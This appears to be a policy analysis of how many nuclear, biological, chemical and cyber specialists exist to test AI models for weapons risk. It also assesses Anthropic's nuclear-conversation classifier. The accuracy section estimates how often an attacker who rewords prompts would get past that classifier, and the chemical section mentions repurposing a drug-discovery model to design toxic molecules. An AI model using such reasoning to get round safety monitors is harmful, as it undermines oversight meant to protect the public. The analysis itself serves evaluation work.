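This approach uses scarce specialists efficiently. Assuming an NNSA specialist spent two minutes checking each label, 300 prompts would take ten hours, and the classifier could then screen any number of conversations. The preceding year of red-teaming must have taken far more specialist time, but none of the public accounts gives the number of specialists or the hours they spent.

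### What 96% accuracy means

According to the published results, the classifier missed 5.2% of the harmful prompts and made no other mistakes, for an overall error rate of 3.8%. About 73% of the prompts must therefore have been harmful (3.8 divided by 5.2). In a set of 300, that is about 219 harmful prompts, of which the classifier missed 11, and 81 harmless ones.

Eighty-one harmless prompts are too few to show that false alarms are rare. A classifier that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless conversations would still have a 44% chance of getting all 81 right. If users had a million conversations about nuclear topics and 100 of them were harmful, that classifier would catch about 95 of the harmful ones and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than one flag in 100 would be correct.

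Anthropic found false alarms once the classifier was running. When the Middle East was in the news, it flagged conversations that were only about current events. A second system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly classified them as harmless. The classifier also flagged prompts from some of Anthropic's own red-teamers, who didn't know it was switched on. In one respect this is more convincing than the synthetic test, because nobody wrote those prompts with the classifier in mind, but Anthropic doesn't say how many prompts the red-teamers sent or how many the classifier missed.

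The 94.8% may also overstate how well the classifier works. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* reports that Anthropic used synthetic prompts for both training and testing, and Anthropic doesn't say whether the final score came from prompts the classifier had never seen. A determined attacker would also try different wordings. If each attempt had an independent 5.2% chance of getting past the classifier, there would be about a 66% chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeded. The attempts it caught would probably draw attention to the account, but only if the account was in the share of traffic that Anthropic monitors.

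More importantly, none of these figures measures whether Claude can help anyone build a nuclear weapon. The classifier sorts conversations by topic. It might flag both a student with a clumsy question and a physicist close to a working design, and someone with access to Restricted Data would still have to read Claude's answers to know which conversation mattered. NNSA's specialists must therefore repeat their tests on each much stronger model, even if the classifier never changes.

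### Can a model reveal a secret it never saw?

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, has a background in nuclear safety and thinks the exercise is security theatre. According to the institute's summary of her argument, a language model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, it has none to reveal and the classifier is moot.

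The usual reply is that people have worked out nuclear secrets without seeing them. Morland did it from interviews and public material. In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who described himself as a below-average physics student, designed a bomb on paper from public information, and the government classified his work. The Nth Country Experiment, in which the government had physicists without weapons experience attempt a design in the 1960s, supports the same conclusion. A model has been trained on far more of the public literature than any of these people read, and it can combine facts from different fields as they did.

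Khlaaf's argument is stronger for some secrets than for others. A model might derive a principle from published physics, but it can't derive the measurements from more than a thousand American nuclear tests. If a design depends on those measurements, a model without them could only produce a guess, and a paper design like Phillips's doesn't show whether the device would work. Obtaining the nuclear material is also a large obstacle, and no chatbot can remove it.

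Her argument also makes a good result harder to interpret. If NNSA's specialists got nothing dangerous out of Claude 3 Sonnet, its safeguards may have worked, or the model may not have been good enough at physics. A model from 2026 could give a different result even without access to classified documents.

The classifier is still useful, because it flags people who seem to want a weapon. A company would want to know about them even if its model couldn't give them any useful information.

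### Have other developers followed?

Anthropic planned to share its method through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group it founded with Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Amazon and Meta joined later. An Anthropic spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily adopt the tool. None of them appears to have announced a classifier based on NNSA's indicators. They may have built one without announcing it, since a company has little reason to disclose exactly what its classifier flags.

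OpenAI has described the same limit on what it can test alone. Its December 2024 system card for o1 said that its nuclear tests used no classified information or Restricted Data, that this left some steps of weapons development out of reach, and that a full assessment would need the Energy Department. OpenAI has since formed close ties with the weapons laboratories. Los Alamos runs OpenAI's reasoning models on its Venado supercomputer, according to CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships*. But the laboratory uses them to speed up national security research, which is different from testing whether they would help a terrorist.

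Smaller developers are worse off. Zhang and Henderson note that private conversations with officials may work for a handful of large companies, and they want a clear process for everyone else. A classifier is also little use for an open-weight model, because anyone can download the model and run it without the developer's filters.

The original partnership may not have survived either. In February 2026, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology (PBS NewsHour, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*, 2026). The company had refused to let the Pentagon use Claude without restrictions. The order gave agencies six months to phase out the technology, and an NNSA spokesperson said the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and all its uses of the technology (Salem, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications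 for NNSA*, 2026).

Anthropic sued, and a California judge blocked the ban in March, but an appeals court sided with the government in April, according to eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington*. In September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting of the company from military contracts, according to Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

It isn't clear whether NNSA still tests Claude. Testing a product doesn't require relying on it, and intelligence agencies have tried Mythos, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, on sensitive government systems. But NNSA's specialists need a copy of each new model in their secure environment, and an official told to remove Anthropic's technology might reasonably hesitate to install more of it.

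Anthropic's 2025 scaling policy had a combined threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but the two weapons thresholds in the Mythos 5.1 card cover only chemical and biological weapons. The card's contents list no nuclear tests. Anthropic may still be doing nuclear testing that it doesn't publish, but readers can't tell from the card.

### How many people could do this work?

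NNSA had just under 1,800 federal employees in October 2025, many of whom oversee contractors. Most of the scientific knowledge is at the three weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, which contractors run for the government. Together, the laboratories employ roughly 40,000 people.

Most of those 40,000 people couldn't judge a bomb design. They include accountants, guards, builders and scientists who work on energy or medicine. The laboratories don't publish how many could, so the table uses two guesses. It also assumes that one in ten of those qualified could spare two eight-hour days a month for AI testing.

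| | Low guess | High guess |
|---|---|---|
| Share of staff able to judge a weapons answer (assumed) | 1% | 5% |
| Specialists | 400 | 2,000 |
| Specialists who can help (assumed) | 40 | 200 |
| Hours available a year | 7,680 | 38,400 |

If a nuclear assessment took as long as the biology assessment estimated earlier, assessing 20 releases a year would take 11,440 hours. The low guess covers about two-thirds of those hours, and the high guess covers more than three times as many. There may well be enough specialists, and they already have the Q clearances that a newcomer would wait months for. It is much more doubtful that their employers would spare them for this work.

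Warhead modernisation takes priority over AI testing for many nuclear weapons specialists. In May 2025 Hoagland, an NNSA official, told a Senate committee that the agency had finished work on the B61-12, a bomb that replaces several older versions and should last at least another 20 years. NNSA expected the first B61-13, a related bomb, almost a year early. It is also working on warheads for cruise missiles, land-based missiles and submarines. Congress monitors these programmes' delivery dates, while tests of private companies' chatbots have no set deadline.

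NNSA is also trying to restart large-scale production of pits, the plutonium cores of nuclear weapons. The law calls for at least 80 a year by 2030, from Los Alamos and a new plant at Savannah River in South Carolina, and NNSA has acknowledged that it will miss the date. Pit production needs people who have worked with plutonium, and few places offer that experience. If a model gave detailed advice on handling plutonium, the best person to judge it would probably be one of the people pit production needs most.

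Nuclear specialists who don't design weapons also have other work. Wendin Smith, the NNSA official who commented on the Anthropic pilot, was in charge of counterterrorism and counterproliferation. People in that field may be better testers than weapons designers because they study what an outsider could build. The Department of Energy's *LLNL FY 2025 Performance Evaluation Report* (2026) credits Livermore with helping to teach an International Atomic Energy Agency course on nuclear security regulations and supporting international exercises. Livermore also tracks the spread of nuclear weapons.

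AI projects are taking up more of the laboratories' time. Congress gave the Energy Department $150 million through 2026 to build AI models with industry, using the laboratories' data. Sandia is developing AI tools for nuclear command and control. Before the federal freeze, Anthropic had offered Claude to Livermore's entire staff, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic makes generative AI widely available at major national lab*. These projects compete with safety testing for the same specialists, but they may also make some specialists better at testing, because a physicist who uses a model every day will have a good idea of where it makes mistakes.

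### The dismissals and furloughs of 2025

In February 2025, during the Trump administration's cuts to the federal workforce, NNSA dismissed about 300 employees, according to press reports, though the Energy Department gave a much lower figure. The agency reversed all but a few dozen of the dismissals within days, but managers had trouble reaching some people who had lost their work email accounts. The episode might still have made specialists take good outside offers more seriously.

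The government shutdown that autumn affected many more people. On 20 October, NNSA furloughed about 1,400 federal employees and kept fewer than 400 at work. This was the agency's first such furlough since it began in 2000. The shutdown ended on 12 November.

Neither event took many weapons scientists away from AI testing directly, because most of them work for the contractors that run the laboratories. However, a federal official has to approve the release of test results to the developer. If that official is furloughed during a shutdown, a laboratory physicist can finish her tests, but the developer gets nothing until the official returns.

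## How many people have hands-on experience with dangerous pathogens?

Nobody publishes a count of the people who know enough about dangerous pathogens to test an AI model. The closest available figure comes from the American register of people approved to handle select agents, the pathogens and toxins that nobody in the country may possess without registration and personal approval. At the end of 2024, 8,902 people at 230 organisations had this approval, according to the Federal Select Agent Program, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Agriculture Department run together. That is far more than the 60 or so part-time biologists that developers might need on the earlier estimate, but the register includes many people who couldn't do the work and leaves out many who could.

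### What the register shows

About half of the organisations (52%) had registered for Tier 1 agents, which carry the greatest risk of deliberate misuse and include the organisms that cause anthrax, plague, smallpox and Ebola. Only eight organisations (3%) had laboratories at biosafety level 4, the highest level. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2024), these laboratories are for agents that are often fatal and have no vaccine or treatment. Five of the eight organisations belong to the federal government.

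The table shows where people with approval work. The approvals add up to more than 8,902 because some people have approval at more than one place.

| Employer | Organisations | Approvals | Approvals per organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universities | 82 | 3,517 | 43 |
| Federal government | 31 | 2,763 | 89 |
| Companies | 39 | 1,221 | 31 |
| State and local government | 66 | 972 | 15 |
| Private non-profits | 12 | 752 | 63 |
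| Total | 230 | 9,225 | 40 |

Universities have the most people, but federal laboratories are probably a better place to look for cleared specialists because they account for 30% of the approvals and only 13% of the organisations.

The number of registered organisations has fallen by 21% since the end of 2015, when the Federal Select Agent Program (2016) counted 291. The decline doesn't necessarily mean the country lost researchers. Seven of the 27 organisations that withdrew in 2015 were state or local laboratories that did only diagnostic work and no longer needed to register. The number of people with approval rose from 8,121 in 2020 to 8,902 in 2024, so the work now takes place at fewer, larger sites.

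Figures from before 2018 are harder to compare. The reports for 2015 and 2016 count only the people approved during each year, 4,426 and 3,982 respectively. The Federal Select Agent Program's *FSAP Infographic 2017* gives 9,916 active assessments, compared with 8,434 in 2018. A 15% fall in one year suggests that the counting method changed. The programme may once have counted people once for each workplace, but doing so in 2024 would have added only 323 to the total, so this probably doesn't explain the whole drop.

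The share of organisations with Tier 1 agents has hardly changed, from 51% in the corrected 2015 report to 52% in 2024. The original 2015 report gave 81%, which the Federal Select Agent Program's *Erratum* (2016) corrected to 51%.

The programme released its 2024 count in September 2025 and doesn't appear to have published one for 2025. Its summary of 2025 inspections includes no headcount. The next count may not be fully comparable because the list of select agents changed in January 2025. People who work only with a pathogen that is removed from the list leave the register, even though they still have the same skills.

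### Why the FBI's check is not a clearance

Everyone on the register has passed a security risk assessment, an electronic records check. Applicants send the FBI a form and two fingerprint cards, and the bureau's Bioterrorism Risk Assessment Group searches for anything that would legally bar them from access. Approval lasts three years.

Most grounds for denying access are matters of record. They include a conviction for a crime punishable by more than a year in prison, unlawful drug use, a dishonourable discharge from the armed forces and being in the country illegally. Citizens of countries that the US government lists as sponsors of terrorism are barred unless they are permanent residents. The FBI also tells the programme if a law enforcement or intelligence agency reasonably suspects the applicant of terrorism or of working for a foreign power.

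Very few people fail the FBI's checks. In 2024, the FBI found 18 people who were legally barred, seven of them because they were in the country unlawfully. From the programme's start to the end of 2015, it carried out 58,734 checks and found 345 people who were barred, or about 0.6%.

Unlike a clearance investigation, the FBI's check involves no interviews or judgement of the applicant's character, and it doesn't require citizenship. A Canadian researcher on a work visa could therefore pass it and handle plague bacteria, but would have almost no chance of getting an American clearance.

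An American with FBI approval to work with Ebola virus still needs a security clearance and a need-to-know before she can read a classified intelligence report about it. The approval would probably do little to speed up that clearance, since investigators would still have to investigate everything the FBI's records check left out. For unclassified testing, a developer could treat the approval as modest reassurance about someone it wants to hire.

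### Who is on the register, and who isn't

The register covers anyone with access to select agents, including professors who design experiments and technicians who prepare samples. People who look after infected animals or maintain the laboratory may also need approval. The programme doesn't publish a breakdown by job, so nobody outside it can say how many of the 8,902 people on the register are scientists.

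Some of the scientists do routine diagnosis. Registered laboratories include clinical ones in public health settings, according to the Congressional Research Service. A scientist in a clinical laboratory may be very good at identifying a dangerous bacterium in a patient's blood but may never have tried to grow it in quantity or alter it. She could help grade some of a model's answers about laboratory technique, but probably not its plan for a new pathogen.

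The programme classes 21 of its more than 60 listed agents and toxins as threats to animals or plants only, including African swine fever virus and a bacterium that wilts crops. Most AI developers worry more about human diseases. But the official categories can be misleading, because avian influenza virus is on the agricultural list and an expert on how it infects people would be very useful.

On the public health side, organisations most often register for three species of *Brucella*, bacteria that usually infect livestock. A *Brucella* specialist may have little to add on a pandemic virus.

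The register also leaves out useful former laboratory workers, who drop off when their approval lapses. The programme granted 4,210 approvals in 2024, of which about 2,900 were probably three-year renewals. That leaves about 1,300 for newcomers and people adding another workplace. Since the register grew by only 303 people over the year, perhaps 1,000 left it. If so, the country gains thousands of former select agent workers each decade. Some will have retired or moved into management, but most will still remember how their experiments failed.

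The register excludes scientists who work abroad, even if they handle the same pathogens, and Americans who work only on unlisted organisms. The virus that causes COVID-19 isn't a select agent, although certain hybrids of it with the original SARS virus are. The rice blast fungus in Anthropic's crop protection exercise isn't on the list either, so the plant disease specialists wouldn't have needed approval to work with it. A biologist who designs proteins on a computer might never need approval, yet she could be the best person to judge an AI model's designs.

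### From 8,902 people to about 12

A rough calculation shows how much the pool shrinks when a test needs a cleared specialist. It assumes that 20% of people on the register lead research, as they would if each leader had four other people in the laboratory. It also assumes that 70% of those leaders are US citizens, that 10% of the citizens hold a security clearance, and that 10% of the cleared citizens can spare two days a month for AI testing.

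The 8,902 people include 1,780 research leaders, of whom 1,246 are citizens. About 125 of the citizens have a security clearance, and about 12 of those have time for AI risk assessment.

Twelve people working two eight-hour days a month could provide 2,304 hours a year. That is about two-thirds of the 3,520 hours estimated earlier for the biology work that benefits most from closed knowledge, and the 12 would still have to know the right pathogens and be available in the right weeks. The list has more than 60 agents and toxins, so a group of 12 would probably have no specialist in some of them.

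Doubling any of the four shares would double the estimate, so the least certain shares matter most. The table shows the estimate when one share changes and the others stay at their starting values.

| Share | Starting value | Low value | People left | High value | People left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead research | 20% | 10% | 6 | 40% | 25 |
| Are US citizens | 70% | 50% | 9 | 90% | 16 |
| Hold a clearance | 10% | 3% | 4 | 30% | 37 |
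| Can spare the time | 10% | 2% | 2 | 20% | 25 |

Citizenship affects the estimate least. Even if every research leader were a citizen, only about 18 people would remain. The share with clearances most affects the high estimate. Thirty per cent is roughly what that share would be if every federal employee on the register held a clearance and nobody else did. This is probably too high, since a CDC scientist studying a disease may never need classified information. The share with time to spare is also very uncertain, because it depends on what their employers allow.

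The estimate ranges from fewer than one person, if all four shares take their low values, to about 190, if all four take their high values. The calculation therefore can't establish that there are 12 suitable people in the United States, but it shows that there could be a severe shortage even with nearly 9,000 people on the register.

The shares also depend on each other. A scientist who leads research at an Army laboratory is more likely than a professor to be cleared, but probably has less freedom to take on outside work. If only 5% of the cleared group could spare the time, the estimate would fall from 12 to 6.

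The 20% may be too low, because some technicians have skills that a developer needs. A technician who has grown viruses for twenty years may know more about why cultures die than the professor who holds the grant.

If citizenship and clearances were not required and 10% of the 1,780 research leaders had the time, 178 people could provide about 34,200 hours a year. That is almost exactly the higher of the two earlier estimates for all biology testing, and it doesn't count former workers or anyone abroad. On these assumptions, the United States has enough pathogen researchers for AI testing but may not have enough with clearances.

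### Growing a pathogen and building a weapon

Pathogen researchers know how to keep an organism alive, how it causes disease and what tends to go wrong in the laboratory. A weapons programme also has to produce the organism in quantity, keep it stable in storage and spread it so that people breathe it in. A vaccine researcher may have spent her whole career without working on any of those last three problems.

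The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had a member with postgraduate training in virology when it sprayed anthrax from the roof of its Tokyo building in 1993. Nobody is known to have caught the disease. The cult had used a harmless vaccine strain, and its sprayer worked badly. A good microbiologist could have recognised the problem with the strain, but it would have taken an engineer to judge the sprayer.

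In 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an Army vaccine researcher, had sent them. He died before any trial, and a National Academies panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, a defensive researcher had enough skill to kill people, though not on the scale of a military weapon.

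The mix of experts therefore depends on the scenario. For a contagious virus, large-scale production and spraying matter less, because infected people pass the disease on. Virologists can judge most of the plan, and the register is a reasonable place to start looking for experts. For anthrax or a toxin, which don't normally spread from person to person, a panel of only pathogen researchers could miss the steps most likely to fail.

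Few people now have direct experience of a state biological weapons programme. The United States ended its offensive programme in 1969, so a scientist who joined it at 25 in its last year would be about 82 today. The Soviet programme continued in secret into the early 1990s, and its youngest scientists are now around 60. Few of them could get an American clearance, and American AI companies could hardly hire those who stayed in Russia.

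Other people know these programmes secondhand. Former United Nations inspectors examined what remained of Iraq's programme, and intelligence analysts study what other states may be doing now. Historians and arms control researchers work from declassified records and interviews, so a developer can consult them without a clearance. They can often explain why a programme failed, but they may not be able to say whether a new technique would have made it succeed.

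Some aerosol specialists are government biodefence researchers, who have long studied airborne agents at Fort Detrick in Maryland, Dugway Proving Ground in Utah and Porton Down in England. Others work for companies that develop inhaled medicines, where they study how particles behave in air and in the lungs. Vaccine manufacturers, and firms that use microbes to make enzymes or food ingredients, employ engineers who know why a process that works in a flask can fail in a large tank.

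Most of the engineers in industry have never handled a select agent, so they need no FBI approval and aren't among the 8,902. There are also many more of them than weapons scientists, and most have no secrets to protect, so they are easier to hire. But they may not know how a dangerous organism differs from the harmless ones they work with. A developer testing an anthrax scenario could pair one of them with a microbiologist from the register, and ask a cleared specialist only what neither can answer.

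## What happened to chemical weapons expertise after the stockpiles were destroyed?

Until July 2023, governments employed large workforces to destroy old chemical weapons, which gave many people direct experience of nerve agents and mustard gas. Most of this work has now stopped. The loss to AI testing is probably smaller than this suggests, because people who destroy chemical weapons don't necessarily know how to make them. Most of the Western chemists who knew how to make them had moved to other work decades earlier.

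### The end of the declared stockpiles

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical weapons but not their production, so many countries kept stockpiles. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans both and requires member states to declare their weapons and destroy them. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) sends inspectors to check that they do. The convention has 193 member states. Israel has signed it without ratifying it, and Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan haven't signed.

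The United States destroyed its last declared chemical munition, a rocket filled with the nerve agent sarin, in Kentucky on 7 July 2023. Costanzi (2023), in *The Chemical Weapons Convention Is Stronger Than You Think*, notes that this completed the destruction of all 72,304 tonnes that member states had declared. Russia, which had the largest stockpile, had finished in 2017.

The American stockpile was once spread over nine sites. Seven were empty by early 2012. Of the last two, the plant at Pueblo, Colorado, finished two weeks before the one in Kentucky. Crews must decontaminate and dismantle a destruction plant's buildings before it closes, so the jobs disappear over several years. Many of the workers are operators, electricians and guards who can move to other industrial sites. The chemists who monitored the air for traces of agent have a rarer skill, but it is mainly in detection.

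Fernando Arias, then director-general of the OPCW, wrote in *The OPCW Is More Necessary Than Ever* (2025) that some of those involved in negotiating the Chemical Weapons Convention expected the organisation to close or shrink to a very small secretariat once the stockpiles were gone. He argued that new technology and recent attacks had made it more necessary.

### Making, weaponising, destroying and detecting

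Chemical weapons work involves four kinds of knowledge, and few people have all of them.

| Knowledge | When large-scale work ended | Who still uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Making agents | 1990 in the United States, the 1950s in Britain | Defence laboratories, in small quantities |
| Turning agents into weapons | About the same time | Inspectors and analysts who study other countries' weapons |
| Destroying weapons | July 2023 for declared stockpiles | Teams that deal with old, abandoned and newly found weapons |
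| Detecting agents and treating victims | It hasn't ended | Defence and forensic laboratories, hospitals, emergency services |

A chemist who joined American production at 25 in its final year would be about 61 today. Younger chemists can still learn to make agents, because the Chemical Weapons Convention lets member states produce small amounts for defensive research. The US Army's chemical biological centre in Maryland and Britain's Porton Down need real agents to test detectors and protective clothing. Their chemists could probably tell whether a laboratory procedure generated by an AI model would work, but making small samples gives them little experience of running a factory.

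The Army also keeps reference samples of agents, which chemists use to check their measurements. Sue Procell expanded that collection and modernised the methods for measuring purity, according to the U.S. Army's *Chemist and Philanthropist, Sue Procell, Retires After 43-Year Career*. Someone with her experience might notice at once if an AI model made an unrealistic claim about purity. A successor can learn the written methods quickly, but probably not what she learned from 43 years of failed batches and odd results.

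Knowledge of how to turn agents into weapons has probably declined the most. The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids members to practise it, so defence researchers study how agents spread only to protect people from them. Syria's programme, the best-documented recent one, ran for four decades, and Syria declared 27 production facilities in 2013. Some of its former staff must know a great deal, but an AI company could hardly hire people who may face prosecution for chemical attacks.

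The end of the stockpiles mainly affected knowledge of how to destroy chemical weapons, and even that survives in places. Chinese and Japanese teams have recovered and destroyed more than 92,000 chemical weapons that Japan abandoned in China at the end of the Second World War, and Arias says they have more to do.

### Retirements and tenure limits

The Army's centre has more than 1,300 civilian experts, including over 200 with doctorates, according to the U.S. Army's *Army 250*. They work in mechanical engineering, chemistry, microbiology and other fields, so far fewer than 1,300 are chemical weapons specialists.

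In its review of 2025, the Army's DEVCOM Chemical Biological Center reported "a notable number of retirements and deferred resignations" among experienced staff. Under deferred resignation, federal employees agreed to leave but stayed on the payroll for some months. The report is good evidence that the centre lost experience, but not of how much or in which fields.

The OPCW loses experienced people because it normally limits professional staff to seven years of service to make room for recruits from more countries. In 2023, 35 inspectors reached the end of their regular tenure, 21 of them team leaders, according to the OPCW's *Rehiring of Inspectors* (2024). Their replacements had less practice than usual because junior inspectors had fewer chances to gain experience during the pandemic and its aftermath.

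Member states have loosened the limit several times. The OPCW may rehire former inspectors for up to three years if it can't find other qualified candidates, but rehired inspectors may fill no more than 20% of inspector posts. Members were due to review this arrangement at their annual conference in November 2026. Since 2023 the director-general has also been able to extend the contracts of up to ten staff, one year at a time, for at most three years.

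In March 2025 the OPCW's Executive Council went further by letting former staff compete for certain posts and serve another seven years (OPCW, 2025). They should normally have been away from the organisation for at least three years, and no more than 20 may hold such posts at once. These exceptions suggest that member states consider the loss of experience a problem, but not one serious enough to abandon the rule.

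The OPCW's *Medium-Term Plan of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons 2025–2028* (2025) includes an aim to prevent the loss of knowledge about making, processing, detecting, analysing and destroying agents. The plan identifies this loss as a risk but doesn't measure how much knowledge the organisation has already lost.

Many inspectors who leave the OPCW presumably return to laboratories, ministries or armed forces at home, so the tenure rule may spread expertise around the world even as it weakens the organisation. It also gives AI developers a steady supply of people who have recently inspected real weapons and need a new job.

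### The laboratories that test samples

When inspectors bring back a sample, the OPCW sends it to laboratories that have passed its tests. The OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026) lists 29 laboratories in 24 countries as of March 2026, four of them temporarily suspended. In May 2025 there were 30 in 25 countries, according to WiredGov's *A quarter century of chemical weapons prevention*.

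A fall of one laboratory is too small to show a decline. The suspensions are more informative because they leave only 25 laboratories that can receive samples. To stay in good standing, a laboratory needs at least two As and a B in its last three tests. Laboratories in India, Japan, Poland and Romania each had at least one C or D in recent tests, so they are probably the four under suspension. Those in India and Japan each got a B in their latest test after two Cs, so they may be recovering.

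The American and British laboratories have had no such trouble. Porton Down, the Army's centre and Lawrence Livermore all met the standard in their last three tests. In each test, a team has 15 days to identify the chemicals in its samples and report the result, and a scientist at Porton Down described working weekends and long hours to finish. These results are the best public evidence that detection skills remain strong, but they don't show whether anyone at the laboratories could judge a plan for using a chemical weapon.

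### New training and new investigations

The OPCW opened its Centre for Chemistry and Technology in May 2023, two months before the last declared chemical weapon was destroyed. The Centre has a modern laboratory, classrooms and training areas. The OPCW also pairs laboratories so that staff from a weaker one can train at a stronger one, according to its *Designated Laboratories*.

Some veterans now teach. Irvine Swahn was a chemist at the Army's centre in 1988 and later verified for the United Nations that Iraq had destroyed its chemical weapons. The Pentagon says he has training expertise based on that work. He can teach students what an abandoned weapons factory looks like, but they won't have seen one operating.

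Recent chemical attacks have given investigators a lot of practice. Costanzi cites a count of 349 chemical attacks in Syria between 2012 and 2019. Assassins used the nerve agent VX in Malaysia in 2017, and attackers used Novichok agents, which were invented in the Soviet Union, against Sergei Skripal in England in 2018 and Alexei Navalny in Russia in 2020. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, OPCW teams have visited Ukraine several times and reported finding banned chemicals at the front.

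Syria has provided the broadest experience. OPCW experts held 28 rounds of consultations with the former government, which amended its declaration 20 times. Nineteen issues were still open when that government fell in December 2024. To find gaps in the declaration, the experts had to compare documents, samples and interviews and work out what a programme of that kind should have contained. AI testers need much the same ability to judge whether a plan is complete.

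In May 2026 inspectors in Syria found extensive documentation and undeclared munitions, including rockets of the type used in the 2013 Ghouta attack (UN Geneva, 2026). Syria then declared another production facility and a newly discovered chemical used to make nerve agents. In August an OPCW team verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first Syrian chemical munitions destroyed under its supervision since 2014, according to the United Nations' *The situation in the Middle East* (2026).

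The bombs were empty, so destroying them was mechanical work and gave no one practice in neutralising a chemical agent. The documents could be more useful for AI testing because they may show which problems delayed a real programme and how its staff solved them. But the OPCW has good reason to keep such details confidential, and an AI developer would probably have access to them only through someone allowed to advise the developer.

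### What an AI assessment needs from them

If a model produces a plan for a nerve agent attack, a defence chemist can judge whether the procedure would make the agent. An industry inspector may know whether somebody could buy the ingredients without attracting attention. A toxicologist can check the claimed doses, but judging whether the finished agent would harm many people takes someone who has studied weapons. A panel of only synthetic chemists could therefore rate the plan as dangerous even if its later steps would fail. Differences in background may be one reason the three chemistry experts who tested Mythos 5.1 disagreed about it.

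Experience with old stockpiles may be of limited help with new threats. Costanzi points out that the Chemical Weapons Convention's lists of controlled chemicals focus on 20th-century weapons and include only one chemical that acts on the central nervous system. A pharmacologist with no weapons experience might be better at assessing a toxic drug than someone who worked at a destruction plant.

Models can suggest unfamiliar chemicals. In a 2022 experiment, researchers changed the settings of a drug-discovery model, and it generated tens of thousands of molecules that it predicted would be very toxic. A prediction doesn't show that anyone could make the molecule, or that it would survive storage. The OPCW's scientific advisers warned in March 2026 that AI tools and automated laboratories could reduce the need for practical expertise. If so, testers need to know which gaps in practical skill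 used to stop people, so they can check whether a model now fills them.

The advisers recommended partnerships between AI developers, chemists and arms control experts, as well as a list of warning signs that someone is misusing an AI tool. Former inspectors would be well placed to help with both.

By a rough calculation, the supply of chemists might be thin. If 100 of the 200 or so people with doctorates at the Army's centre know chemical agents well, and ten of them could each spare two days a month for AI testing, they could provide 1,920 hours a year. If the chemistry work that benefits most from closed knowledge takes half as long as the equivalent biology work, 20 model releases would need 1,760 hours. The centre could barely cover this alone, and if one of the ten retired, the other nine could provide only 1,728 hours, which would be too few.

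### Who is hiring chemical weapons experts?

AI companies are now advertising for these people. In the advert for its *Policy Manager* post, described earlier, Anthropic asks for a doctorate in chemistry, chemical engineering or a related field. Cyber Daily's *5 years of experience required* (2026) gives the salary as $245,000 to $285,000. Pay for most American civil servants is capped at a little under $200,000, so the Army would struggle to match even the lower figure.

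Anthropic's *Policy Manager, Chemical Weapons and High Yield Explosives* describes a job that covers much of a hazard assessment. The holder would design tests of a model's chemical and explosives capabilities, develop threat scenarios and find ways to prevent misuse. One person could hardly know all the relevant chemistry and explosives, so the job probably also requires knowing which outside experts to consult.

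Anthropic had advertised the post by mid-March 2026, and another listing is dated 28 April (Anthropic, 2026). The company may have had trouble filling the post or wanted more than one person, but job sites also repost old adverts. Axios' *Help wanted* (2026) reports that by July Anthropic had 32 openings for people to prevent misuse of its models, including analysts for chemicals and explosives. These adverts show that the company wanted specialists, but not whether it found them.

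Government institutes need similar people, and the Army has to replace every chemist a company hires from its centre. Former OPCW inspectors might be a better source, since the tenure rule would have made most of them leave anyway. But they come from many countries, and an American developer may need an export licence before showing a foreign inspector the model outputs it most wants checked. Former inspectors must also keep what they learned on inspections confidential.

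## Where do offensive cyber specialists work?

Intelligence agencies, military contractors, exploit brokers, large technology firms and AI developers all compete for people who can break into well-defended software. These specialists find unknown flaws and turn them into reliable attacks. Many of them learned their trade without a security clearance, which bomb designers could not do. An AI developer can therefore hire them directly, but it has to outbid the other organizations that want them.

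### A small part of the cybersecurity workforce

ISC2, a professional association, estimated in 2024 that the world had about 5.5 million cybersecurity workers and needed another 4.8 million. Such figures are little use for judging the supply of AI testers. Most of the 5.5 million set up firewalls, respond to alerts or check that companies follow security rules, and few have written an attack on a modern browser. The 4.8 million also counts all the staff organisations think they need, even those they can't afford to hire.

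To take over a phone when its owner opens a web page, a specialist needs one flaw to run her own code in the browser, a second to get out of the closed-off area where the browser runs that code, and a third to take control of the operating system. Specialists call this an exploit chain. If each step works 90% of the time, the whole chain works only about 73% of the time. An intelligence agency may get one chance at a target, so it will pay a great deal for someone who can make the chain more reliable without crashing the phone or alerting its owner.

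Most break-ins don't require such skill. In October 2025 Dartmouth College brought together thirty experts from government, industry, universities and venture capital to discuss offensive cyber work. Several of them thought stolen passwords, human error or a weak supplier could often achieve the same result at minimal cost, according to *From Chaos to Capability* by DeSombre Bernsen and Bratus. An ordinary security engineer can judge whether a model is good at such attacks. AI developers need the rarer specialists to judge whether an attack like the browser exploit that Astra produced would work against a current, fully protected product.

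Nobody publishes a count of people with this narrower skill. Many employers don't disclose that they do the work at all.

### Who employs them

The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own, is the best-known American employer of offensive cyber specialists. Britain's GCHQ and the Australian Signals Directorate do similar work. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that tens of thousands of military staff, civilians and contractors work at the NSA's headquarters site in Maryland. Most of them don't write exploits. CAISI also has a cyber team, though a much smaller one, so VandeHei's claim that the NSA is the only federal agency with the skills and staff to red-team the top models seems too strong.

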